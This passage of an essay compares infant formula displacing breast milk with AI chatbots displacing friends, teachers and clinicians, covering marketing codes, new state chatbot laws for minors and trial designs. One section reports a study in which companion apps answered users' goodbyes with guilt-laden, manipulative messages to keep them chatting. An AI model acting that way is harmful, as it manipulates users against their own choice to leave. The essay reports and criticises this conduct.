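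Hospitals could give the time saved to patients or use it to read more scans. In either case, 44% less reading means that much less practice. Milk supply falls roughly in proportion to any drop in breastfeeding, but a skill may need only a certain amount of practice to maintain, and a radiologist who reads thousands of mammograms a year might keep her skill by reading little more than half as many. The risk is greater for trainees, who need those scans to become radiologists.

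## Who chooses the substitute, who gains and how it is sold

A radiologist usually knows when her hospital starts using AI to read scans, but a friend who gets fewer calls because the caller now talks to a chatbot may never find out why. Formula differs from both cases because the mother, who makes the milk it replaces, is usually the one who decides to use it. The baby drinks what its parents provide. Breastfeeding takes up the mother's sleep and working hours and can be uncomfortable, and formula relieves some of that burden.

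The person who gets help from an AI companion or adviser usually chooses it, and usually nobody asks the friend, teacher or clinician who used to give that help.

| Case | Who chooses | Who gets the substitute | Who supplied the natural input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A mother buys formula | Mother | Baby | Mother |
| A nurse gives a newborn a bottle at night | Nurse | Baby | Mother |
| A family in the 1880s buys formula and dismisses its wet nurse | Parents | Baby | Wet nurse |
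| A woman talks to a companion instead of a friend | The woman | The woman | Friend |
| A son sets up a companion for his widowed father and visits less | Son | Father | Son |

The friend is more like the wet nurse than the nursing mother, because other people decided that they no longer needed the wet nurse. The son is in much the same position as a mother buying formula. He would otherwise provide the company himself, he gains the free time, and his father gets the substitute, although his father is better able to refuse it than a baby is.

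### Who sees the loss and who pays for it

A nursing mother has unusually good information about what she gives up by using formula. She notices when her breasts fill more slowly, she knows how tired she is, and she sees the baby every day. But she can't see how the baby would have fared on more breast milk. Even a rough estimate of that took a trial of 17,000 mothers.

An AI user knows how she feels after a chat but sees little of how her chatbot use affects her friend. The friend notices fewer calls but can't tell whether the cause is a chatbot, a new job or a grudge. As a result, nobody can compare what the user gained with what the friend lost.

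Suppose a weekly call is worth 5 to the woman who makes it and 3 to her friend, after allowing for the friend's time. A chatbot is worth 6 to the woman, so she switches and gains 1. Her friend loses 3, leaving them 2 worse off together. But if the friend finds the calls draining, so that each is worth −2 to her, the same switch leaves them 3 better off. The woman switches in both cases because only her own gain affects her choice. Economists call an effect on someone who had no part in the decision an *externality*. A mother choosing formula may misjudge what the baby loses, but she has every reason to consider it.

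Some people interviewed about their AI partners were glad not to burden their friends, but they may be wrong about how their friends would feel. In experiments that Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake published in 2008, people who had to ask strangers for help underestimated, by as much as half, how likely the strangers were to agree. If people misjudge friends in the same way, some users who think they are sparing a friend are depriving that friend of a welcome conversation.

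A mother who stops nursing has more free time in the evenings, and perhaps keeps her wages. A doctor on a salary loses nothing when a patient asks a chatbot about a sore throat. A private tutor replaced by a chatbot loses the fee, and a friend loses whatever support she used to get in return, and neither is compensated. But a friend who had answered midnight phone calls for a year may gain the most from the chatbot, even if she doesn't know about it.

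Whether people are relieved or abandoned when a substitute replaces them depends on whether they wanted to continue. Enslaved wet nurses had good reason to welcome a substitute, but wet nurses who lived on their wages had reason to fear one. Some mothers are relieved to stop nursing, while others stop months before they had planned. The only way to know whether friends and teachers want to keep giving company and advice is to ask them, but studies of AI companions have so far asked only the users.

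### When there is too little milk

The argument about displacement holds only if there was a natural input to displace. Del Castillo-Hegyi and colleagues describe a baby for whom there was very little breast milk. He was born by caesarean at 39 weeks, weighing 3,360 grams, in an American hospital certified as "Baby-Friendly", which means it aims to give newborns only breast milk unless there is a medical reason for something else. His mother wanted to breastfeed exclusively but had several risk factors for a low milk supply, including a hormonal disorder, diabetes in pregnancy and breasts that had not changed while she was pregnant.

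On the second day a lactation consultant noted that the mother could not express any milk. The baby cried whenever he was off the breast and fed for an hour or more at a time. At 53 hours he had lost 9.7% of his birth weight. Staff nevertheless gave his feeding technique the top score of 10, and the family went home at about 64 hours with an appointment for the next day. The mother recalled that staff had told her not to supplement with formula. About twelve hours after the family left, she found him limp and not breathing. Doctors restarted his heart, but his brain was badly damaged, and he died at 19 days after they withdrew life support.

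The autopsy attributed the cardiac arrest to *hypernatremic dehydration*, in which a lack of water leaves too much sodium in the blood. It could not rule out suffocation, but dehydration fits better because the baby's heart restarted after fluids and not after ventilation alone.

At the usual allowance of 110 kilocalories (kcal) per kilogram, this baby needed about 370 kcal a day. An average mother's milk provides about 30 kcal on the first day, 100 on the second, 207 on the third and 313 on the fourth. Healthy newborns live partly on their reserves until the milk supply increases, but his mother was probably making far less than the average.

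A single case can't show how common such deaths are, and members of the Fed Is Best Foundation helped write the report. But milder cases are not rare. In one study of breastfed newborns who had lost at least a tenth of their weight, 5% had sodium levels of 150 or more, and researchers have found early developmental delay in babies above that level. The trials of small supplements after each feed suggest that formula could prevent such cases with little risk to breastfeeding in the early months.

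The staff were protecting breastfeeding, and nobody checked closely enough whether the baby was getting any milk. People who want to protect friendship from chatbots could make the same mistake if they assume that a lonely man with three contacts in his phone has friendships to lose, when none of the three ever answers.

### Formula and paid work

Formula also changed how mothers could spend their days. Albanesi and Olivetti (2007) estimate in *Gender Roles and Technological Progress* that pregnancy and nursing took up over 60% of women's prime years until the first decades of the twentieth century. That would be more than 12 of the 20 years between ages 20 and 40.

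A bottle takes about as long to give as a breastfeed, but someone else can give it. A baby who feeds every three hours needs about three feeds during a nine-hour absence. Before formula, a mother who left for that long put her baby at risk unless she had a wet nurse. Albanesi and Olivetti say formula reduced women's *comparative advantage* in infant care, meaning that a father or grandmother could feed the baby nearly as well.

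Albanesi and Olivetti give formula a smaller part than this suggests in their later paper, *Gender Roles and Medical Progress* (2016). They argue that safer childbirth was essential to the joint rise in births and in married women's employment in the United States between 1930 and 1960, while formula played an "important auxiliary role". Until the mid-1930s, childbirth and its complications were the second most common cause of death among women of childbearing age, and for every woman who died, 20 suffered pregnancy-related conditions that made paid work difficult. The American death rate in 1930 was roughly 7 per 1,000 births, which would mean 140 women with such conditions per 1,000 births, or one in seven.

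The causation could also run the other way, because mothers who wanted or needed jobs had more reason to buy formula. This may have happened among middle-class families in Chile. It is therefore uncertain how much formula contributed to the growth of women's employment, but the time it freed went to the women who had been supplying the milk.

AI could free the people it stands in for in a similar way. A daughter who takes ten anxious calls a day from her father might keep her job if a companion took eight of them. This requires her father to be content with the exchange, but it requires no new evidence that companions are warm or intelligent. But when the user chooses the companion, the person whose time is freed may not have wanted that.

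### Trials in which the alternative was no help

Chatbots should look best where no person is available, and two trials come close to testing that. In 2025 Michael Heinz and his colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they trained to deliver psychotherapy. They recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list.

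Among participants with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The chatbot's effect is the difference of 3.5 points, a substantial improvement. The waiting list matters as a comparison because people often seek treatment when they feel worst and then recover somewhat without it.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list tests whether it is better than having no treatment yet, not whether it is as good as a therapist. The comparison may slightly overstate the chatbot's benefit, because people who expect treatment soon may put off other ways of helping themselves. Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result doesn't carry over to an unsupervised companion app. For someone who would otherwise wait six months,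 the waiting list is the right comparison. It would be the wrong one if a health service cited such results as a reason to hire fewer therapists, because the chatbot would then be replacing therapists.

The other trial took place in secondary schools in Nigeria, where classes are often large and qualified teachers scarce. Martín De Simone and his colleagues at the World Bank randomly assigned some first-year senior students to practise English with a GPT-4 chatbot in a six-week after-school programme. Those students scored 0.23 SD higher in English than students outside the programme, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the difference was 0.31 SD, which the researchers equated to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling.

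The second figure sounds enormous partly because students in such schools learn so little in an ordinary year. The programme also gave students extra hours, computers and a teacher in the room to guide them as well as a chatbot, and any of these could have raised their scores. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so the trial shows only that the whole package worked better than no lessons. Measuring the chatbot's contribution would take a third group with the same hours and teachers but ordinary textbooks. The trial also can't show what a chatbot achieves in a school without a teacher, since teachers ran the sessions.

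The Turkish school experiment had something close to that third group, and students with a plain chatbot did worse on the test than students with books. The two results are compatible, because extra practice with a chatbot may be much better than no practice and still worse than the same practice with a book.

### Saleswomen in uniform and free tins

Formula companies also sold to mothers who had milk. *The Baby Killer*, a 1974 pamphlet by the journalist Mike Muller for the British charity War on Want, described how companies in Africa and elsewhere sent "milk nurses" to maternity wards and homes. Only some of these saleswomen were trained nurses, but they wore uniforms like a nurse's. A new mother had little way of knowing that the woman advising her worked for the manufacturer.

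Companies also gave hospitals free formula, and mothers went home with a sample. A 400-gram tin makes about three litres, enough to feed a newborn for about five or six days. Unlike a free sample of soap, the tin could make the customer less able to do without the product. A mother who used it instead of nursing could have much less milk by the time it ran out, and would then have to buy another.

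In a 2000 Cochrane review, Ann Donnelly and her colleagues pooled nine randomised trials of formula samples, with 3,730 North American women. Mothers who left hospital with a formula company's gift pack were less likely to breastfeed exclusively at every later check. So the samples displaced some breast milk, but they did not seem to make mothers stop breastfeeding altogether any sooner. The trials took place in rich countries, where a mother could more easily get help to restore her supply.

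### What the 1981 Code bans and how it has worked

In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with only the United States voting against. The National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024) summarises the Code's articles. Companies should not advertise formula to the public, give mothers samples or gifts, or contact them directly. They should not use hospitals to promote formula or offer health workers inducements. Sales staff should not educate mothers or earn bonuses based on formula sales, which rules out the milk nurse's job. Labels should state that breastfeeding is superior, explain how to prepare the product safely, and not idealise it in pictures or wording.

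The Code allows shops to sell formula, and its preamble recognises a "legitimate market for infant formula" when mothers do not breastfeed or do so only partly. Companies may give health workers scientific and factual information, and may donate formula or sell it cheaply to institutions for babies who have to be fed on it. UNICEF UK's *The International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* notes that families who bottle-feed keep their right to information and care.

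The Code legally binds companies only in countries that have passed it into law. By April 2020, 136 of the WHO's 194 member states had passed at least part of it. WHO rated only 25 of those countries' laws as substantially in line with the Code, and 69 of the 136 had adopted only some provisions. UNICEF UK describes British enforcement as "inconsistent and partial".

Marketing remains widespread. In 2022 WHO and UNICEF published a survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries. Just over half had come across formula marketing, and the share was 84% in Britain and 97% in China. Much of this marketing has moved online, where it can pass for advice from another parent. WHO's *Guidance on regulatory measures aimed at restricting digital marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2023) concludes that exposure to digital marketing increases purchases and use. World sales of formula per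 child doubled between 2005 and 2019.

None of this proves that the Code failed, because nobody knows how much formula companies would have sold without it. Comparing countries with strict and weak laws wouldn't settle the matter either, because governments that pass strict laws may also train more midwives or pay for longer maternity leave. The milk nurse has largely gone, and a ban on free hospital supplies is easy to check, but the Code has been weakest where advertising is hard to recognise.

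### Selling chatbots

The closest parallel to free formula samples is free access for students. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada its paid ChatGPT plan free until the end of May, which covered most final exams, and Google offered American students its paid AI plan free until their exams a year later. A student who has a chatbot write her essays for a term may find it harder to write the next one alone. But her skill will fade more slowly than a mother's milk supply, and she can fall back on a free version or the library. Free access also gives poorer students what richer ones can buy. The comparison with formula samples is therefore only partly fair. It would be fairer if a company cut off the free version of a tool that students could no longer work without.

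Companion apps are more like the milk nurse, because the app itself persuades people to keep using it. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to one of the six most popular companion apps. In about two in five, the app replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted that she would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral farewell did. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The messages also made people more likely to say they would give up the app, so a company that measures only time spent in the app may be harming its business.

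A user who says goodbye may be leaving to have dinner with someone, so each extra minute this tactic keeps them chatting is more likely than the average minute to replace time with other people or sleep. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes such attempts to draw lonely users back as potentially "emotional manipulation". It cites a 17-year-old in Texas with autism who became more isolated after growing attached to a chatbot, and whose parents tried to limit his use.

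### The California and New York laws

New York and California have both regulated companion chatbots since 2025. New York's first law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person, WSHU (2025) reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) describes similar rules in California's first law on suicide and on telling users that the chatbot isn't human. For minors, the California law also requires reminders to take a break and limits sexual material, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

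California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a much stricter law for under-18s on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with notifications and long-term memory off. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child more than the context warrants.

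The law's main duties start on 1 July 2027. It also deletes the 2025 rules for minors but sets no later date for that change, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. Unless another law fills the gap, the old protections for children will lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new ones begin.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's second law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors, and it requires companies to check that a user is an adult before offering them. The features include flattery, encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from other people, and messages suggesting that the chatbot is human or has a personal or professional relationship with the user. The chatbot also may not use personal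 or health information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier. The law covers any generative AI system that holds an adaptive conversation, including general assistants, unless the system is confined to a narrow task.

| What the 1981 Code asks of formula companies | Nearest rule for chatbots used by minors |
| --- | --- |
| No free samples for mothers | None |
| No advertising to the public | None for the chatbot itself; California restricts the advertising a child sees while chatting |
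| No direct contact with mothers | California: notifications off by default |
| No suggestion that formula equals breast milk | Both states: no claim to be human |
| No sales bonuses for staff who deal with mothers | New York: no maximising engagement at the expense of safety guardrails |
| A label stating that breastfeeding is superior | A notice that the user is talking to an AI |

The California time limit caps the total time that chat can displace, but not the amount displaced per hour. If each hour of chat replaces fifteen minutes with other people, a two-hour limit caps the loss at thirty minutes. People in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day, so this limit would affect only very heavy users. It also applies to each company separately, so a child using apps from three companies could still chat for six hours. The bans on discouraging breaks and encouraging secrecy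 are better targeted, because they concern whether the child gets back to other people.

Both laws protect children from the product, but they give adults little beyond the rules on disclosure and suicide. Neither was written with the child's friends in mind, and a friend or teacher whom the child stops talking to has no standing under either.

### Whether chatbots need a similar code

The Code restricts what companies may do to persuade mothers, in order to protect babies, who can't choose for themselves. Children who use companions have a similar claim to protection. Adults who use them are choosing for themselves, and any loss to their friends is probably small and has not yet been measured. The case for copying the whole Code is therefore weaker for adults than for children.

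Some of its rules don't need that justification. An adult who says goodbye to a chatbot has chosen to leave, and a rule against guilt-laden replies protects that choice. The same holds for a rule against chatbots posing as licensed therapists, the counterpart of banning the nurse's uniform. Limits on how long adults may chat would be much harder to defend, because they override the user's choice instead of restraining the seller.

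Critics usually object that rules are paternalistic, even rules for children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a Washington think tank, opposes blanket bans and age checks and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. California's time limits partly address this objection, since parents can change them. But a child whose parents haven't linked an account can't get the limits changed, and that child may be the one with the least help at home.

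Broad rules can also remove the gains. Before Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, the industry argued that it would deprive children of AI tutors, Newsday reported. New York's business lobby made a similar argument against the bill that became the new law, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but the law's wording lends it some support. A tutor that remembers on Thursday that fractions upset a pupil on Tuesday might break the twelve-hour rule.

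Stigma is a more serious objection, because it falls on the people who most need the substitute. A label stating that breast milk is best reaches both mothers who can choose and mothers who have no milk. It can only make the second group feel guilty or, as in the dehydration case, delay using formula. A notice that human friends are better than chatbots would mostly reach people who already know that but have no friends. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that most companion users would still rather talk with friends and family. It would be more useful to tell users what the product can't do, such as notice that they have stopped eating, and where to find a person who can.

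The Code's exception for donated supplies could be a model for rules on free access to chatbots. Under the Code, companies can give formula to institutions for babies who need it, but they cannot give samples to every new mother. A comparable rule would let companies supply chatbots free to clinics with long waiting lists or schools without enough teachers, and the clinic or school would decide who gets them. It would not allow free trials aimed at lonely people. The rule's main weakness is that it would need an independent person to judge need, and many isolated people never see a clinic or school.

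Regulators could in principle police chatbots more easily than formula salesmen, because they can test the product itself by posing as users and repeatedly saying goodbye. But the law's terms have to be clear enough to test. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". "Great question" might count as flattery under New York's wording. California's test is whether praise is out of proportion to the context, which gives companies more leeway and makes violations easier to dispute.

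Both states have substantial penalties, up to $25,000 per violation in New York and $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations in California, where injured children can also sue. California's independent audit requirement is weaker. The first audits are due by 2029, and companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most firms that make only companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The largest companies can comply most easily, and OpenAI supported the California law (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

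Companies also help write the rules. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms have been pressing states for wording that exempts some of their main products. Formula makers found a similar gap in Britain, where they may not advertise infant formula but may advertise "follow-on" milk for older babies under the same brand. New York's broad definition leaves less room for such gaps than a law covering only apps marketed as companions.

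American courts may limit what any code can do. Mion (2026), in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, is suing New York over compulsory warnings about addictive features on social media, arguing that they violate free speech. If NetChoice wins, a compulsory warning on companion apps would be open to the same challenge. States can still use older laws against deceptive selling. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults.

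## Which studies would settle the question

When New York and California limited companion chatbots for children, their legislatures could not know whether chatbots make the children's friends harder to reach, because no researcher has asked the friends.

### What to measure

To test the first premise, that the product displaces the natural input, studies need to measure the displacement ratio. A trial that randomly changes how long people chat can estimate this ratio as in Belarus, by dividing the change in time spent with other people by the change in chat time. The estimate would be misleading if the app affected time with other people in ways other than taking up users' time, for example if a two-minute chat persuaded someone to drop a friend.

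The second premise is about the people an AI stands in for, such as friends and advisers, so studies need to measure how well and how willingly those people respond when somebody asks them for help. They should compare the friends and advisers of people who use the AI with those of people who don't, both during use and after it stops.

Testing the third premise requires comparing the welfare of people randomly assigned to use an AI companion or adviser with that of people assigned not to. Researchers should also report the difference separately for groups that may fare differently, such as people with many friends and people with few.

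The fourth premise is that what holds for formula holds for AI. To test it, a study could compare how far capacity falls in each kind of source for each 10% drop in use, and how long it takes to recover. But if good studies of AI answered the first three questions, nobody would need to argue from formula.

### A trial with 12,000 people

The largest randomised trial so far of the first and third premises comes from France. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes how one group of adults was asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The people who chatted ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial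 had 12,365 participants and that those who chatted also spent less time in person with friends and family.

Smaller trials that gave people chatbots found no such displacement, perhaps because they had too few participants to detect it. In a trial with 4,000 people per group, a difference of about 0.04 SD is statistically significant, so the French effects could be real but very small.

The chats were too short to replace a whole dinner, so they must have reduced time with other people in some other way. One of the researchers, Louis Fréget, suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations might prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out. But thinking about personal problems every day might have that effect without any AI. A third group that wrote about its problems in a diary would show how much the chatbot contributed. UBC's trial with first-year students had a journal group,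 though its members wrote only one sentence a day.

In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) predicted in advance that people would meet friends more often if AI complements company and less often if it replaces it. They planned to count the lunches and dinners participants ate alone over the previous week, and their meetings with friends or relatives. The trial recorded days of AI use rather than minutes, so it can show how many extra dinners alone go with each extra day of chatting, but not how many minutes of company go with each minute of chat. Participants rated their relationships with partners, relatives and friends, who did not take part themselves.

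### Seven designs and their models

| Design | What it isolates | What can go wrong | Nearest formula study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give new users a chatbot by lottery | Effects in the first weeks | Habits and friendships have no time to change | Flaherman's trials of small supplements |
| Encourage human contact by lottery | Benefits of more contact, and whether chatbot use falls | The contact may replace television instead of chat | The Belarus programme (PROBIT) |
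| Deactivation experiment | What existing users regain quickly | Lost friends may not return in time, and the heaviest users may refuse | Relactation programmes, mostly without a lottery |
| Lottery among whole schools or clinics | Effects that reach everyone who shares a source | Few groups, so imprecise results | PROBIT's lottery among hospitals |
| Staggered launch | Long-run effects on a whole society | Something else changes at the same time | The Nestlé study |
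| Service outage | Whether sources can meet a sudden rise in demand | It lasts hours, and users wait or switch chatbots | The 2022 formula shortage |
| Twins or siblings | Effects apart from family background | The lonelier twin may choose the chatbot | American sibling comparisons |

A programme modelled on PROBIT would promote human contact instead of restricting chatbots, so researchers would not have to persuade anyone to give one up. Some housing schemes for older people, chosen by lottery, might get a lunch club and a rota of phone calls. Researchers would then track how much company residents had, how much they used chatbots and how lonely they were. If company rose and chatbot use stayed the same, the two would not be close substitutes for these residents. The programme would need time to settle in before anyone judged it, since Brenøe and colleagues report that the Belarusian hospitals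 took at least a year to put theirs fully into practice.

Staggered launches are harder to find for AI than for formula. Nestlé entered countries over several decades, whereas ChatGPT launched in much of the world on the same day, so researchers have to compare activities it could replace with activities it couldn't. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for the discussion site Reddit. In communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly, posts rose by about 5% relative to comparison communities. The rise could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

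That is far from the drop of about a quarter on Stack Overflow. An earlier study of Reddit's advice communities had found a drop of 8.3%. Displacement may differ between sites, since people may go to Reddit for conversation as well as answers. The study would also understate the fall if its comparison communities lost questions to ChatGPT too.

State laws could show what happens when teenagers' access to AI companions is restricted. Researchers could survey teenagers in New York and neighbouring states before and after January 2027, and again when California's limits start. But companies may find it simpler to apply one set of rules to every American child, which would leave no comparison group.

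Outages affect everyone at once, so they test the people who give help as well as those who seek it. If ChatGPT fails for an afternoon, researchers can check whether forums and helplines get more questions and whether the people there answer as quickly as usual. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) lists outages among the natural events that can help identify the effects of social media. Users could also keep diaries of whom they turned to. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used diaries to study office workers who went without language models. But most people can put off a question for an afternoon, so an outage will reveal little about friendships.

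Twin studies control for family background, but twins also keep each other company. If one twin starts talking to an AI companion and spends 30 fewer minutes a day with his brother, the brother loses the same 30 minutes, so comparing the twins would show no loss. Sibling studies of formula avoid this problem because giving one child formula rarely reduces the milk another gets.

### Why a lottery among individuals misses the source

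The same problem affects trials that assign chatbots to individual pupils. Suppose a chatbot adds 2 points to the test score of every pupil who has it. The teacher hears fewer questions and teaches less well, which lowers every pupil's score by 2 points if half the class has the chatbot and by 4 points if the whole class does.

| Share of the class with the chatbot | Average score, pupils with it | Average score, pupils without it |
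| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 60 |
| Half | 60 | 58 |
| All | 58 | – |

A trial that gives the chatbot to a random half of each class finds a benefit of 2 points, even though a class in which everyone has the chatbot scores 2 points lower than a class in which nobody has it. The trial misses the harm because weaker teaching lowers both halves' scores equally. Formula trials seldom have this problem, since each mother usually feeds one baby, so randomizing babies also randomizes mothers.

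Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, similarly argues that most social media trials can't show what would happen if everyone quit, because participants quit while nearly all their friends carry on. He recommends assigning whole groups instead, and suggests doing the same for generative AI. Effects on other people can be much larger than effects on participants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Facebook message about voting produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and 280,000 more among their friends.

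The usual solution is to hold two lotteries. The first decides what share of each group gets the product, and the second decides who gets it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested a job-search programme for young unemployed people this way, with the share drawn separately for each local labour market. After eight months participants were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain seems to have come at the expense of eligible people who weren't in the programme. A comparison within one city would have counted the whole gain as a benefit of the programme.

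For chatbots, the useful comparison is between pupils who don't have one, in classes where different shares of pupils do. In the example, these pupils score 58 when half the class has the chatbot and 60 when nobody does. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, provide tests of whether such an effect on bystanders exists and whether it exceeds a chosen size.

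Assigning whole schools still can't capture changes across a country. If a health service closes its advice line because most patients now ask chatbots, patients in the comparison group lose it too. Detecting such a loss requires comparing regions or countries, as in the Nestlé study.

### Enrolling friends, teachers and clinicians

None of these designs can test the second premise unless researchers also measure the people the AI stands in for. Friends and partners are the hardest to enrol. According to the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, most young adults who regularly used an AI romantic companion had not fully told their real-life partner about it. If researchers asked users to bring their partners into a study, they would get mostly couples in which the partner already knew, and the invitation might reveal the companion to those who didn't.

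A better study would recruit a whole group, such as a school year or a student residence, before anyone gets a chatbot. Every participant could privately name the people they turn to and say how readily they would help each of the others, so that each person is studied as both a user and a source of help. After a few months, researchers could compare how willing people are to help those who were assigned a companion and those who weren't. They could check these answers against records of how quickly participants reply to each other's messages.

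Researchers could ask teachers to predict what share of the class will get each test question right. A teacher who no longer hears pupils' questions will probably predict less accurately. Researchers could also post the same questions on a forum every few months and record the speed and quality of the answers. In both cases they need to track the people who stop teaching or answering. If ten of a forum's forty volunteers stop answering and the other thirty are as good as ever, testing only the thirty would miss the loss.

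Clinicians could read the same set of recorded cases without AI at the start of the study, while they are using AI in their work, and after they stop. Differences between patients then couldn't explain a change in the clinicians' results, as they might have in the Polish colonoscopy study.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US veterans' hospitals and clinics that got AI devices with 97 that didn't. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. The study measured performance with AI available, so the effect on unaided skill is still unknown. The health service later decided to buy devices for all its facilities, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI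 & Hepatology News). That leaves no comparison group without AI for measuring the effect on skill.

The service could still compare facilities that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later by briefly switching the devices off in both. Detecting a fall in unaided detection from 51% to 48% would take about 4,350 colonoscopies per group, and more to account for differences between doctors. The service performs about 4,600 a week. But if AI raises detection by 4.2 percentage points, 4,350 examinations without it would miss adenomas in about 180 more patients than the same number with it. Doctors could avoid most of that harm by looking first without AI and then again with it, though they might look less carefully the first time if they know they will use AI afterward.

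### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)² ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

A trial with two equal groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or 15.7 ÷ d², people per group to detect an effect of d standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning that it will detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 SD when people gave up AI assistants, and detecting an effect of that size takes 15.7 ÷ 0.01 = 1,570 people per group.

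A study that assigns whole classes needs more people than one that assigns individual pupils, because pupils in the same class have similar results. With 30 pupils per class and a within-class correlation of 0.05, it needs 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45 times as many.

| Effect to detect | People per group, individual lottery | Pupils per group, class lottery | Classes per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
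| 0.20 SD | 390 | 960 | 33 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 3,850 | 129 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 10,680 | 357 |

Effects of 0.06 SD do occur. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that giving up Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.060 SD.

With groups of 306 and 319 people, a simple comparison can detect an effect of about 0.22 SD. Zhao and colleagues planned their AI deactivation experiment to detect 0.3 SD and found 0.10 SD. They could detect an effect that small because they surveyed people up to five times and adjusted for their initial answers, which lowered the detectable effect to about 0.13 SD. An estimate still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, a trial like this will either miss it or give an estimate nearly twice as large.

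Measuring people before the trial is the cheapest way to gain precision. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs 800 people per group instead of 1,570.

Effects on teachers are much harder to detect than effects on pupils, because each class has only one teacher. A trial with 129 classes per group can detect an effect of 0.10 SD on pupils, but on their teachers it can detect only effects of about 0.35 SD or larger. Adjusting for earlier scores might lower that to 0.25 SD. Detecting a decline of 0.10 SD in teachers would take nearly as many teachers as the table lists people for an individual lottery, even if each taught only one class. A trial could therefore miss a decline in teachers because it included too few of them.

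Suppose time with other people has a standard deviation of 120 minutes a day and the displacement ratio is 0.25. A trial that adds 20 minutes of chat a day would reduce company by 5 minutes, or 0.04 SD, and would need about 9,000 people per group to detect the effect. A trial that adds 80 minutes would need about 570 per group. Trials of long-term companion users, who may chat that much, could be far smaller than trials of newcomers. Testing whether harm depends on friendships takes about four times as many people as testing for an overall harm of the same size, because researchers must compare the effects in two halves of the sample.

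Precision also depends partly on who gives the test. If scores at 16 had varied as much between clinics as they did in the Belarus trial's first IQ tests, the 13,427 children tested would have given only about as much precision as 100 independent children. The computer test used at 16 gave as much precision as roughly 1,000 to 2,500.

### Registered trials

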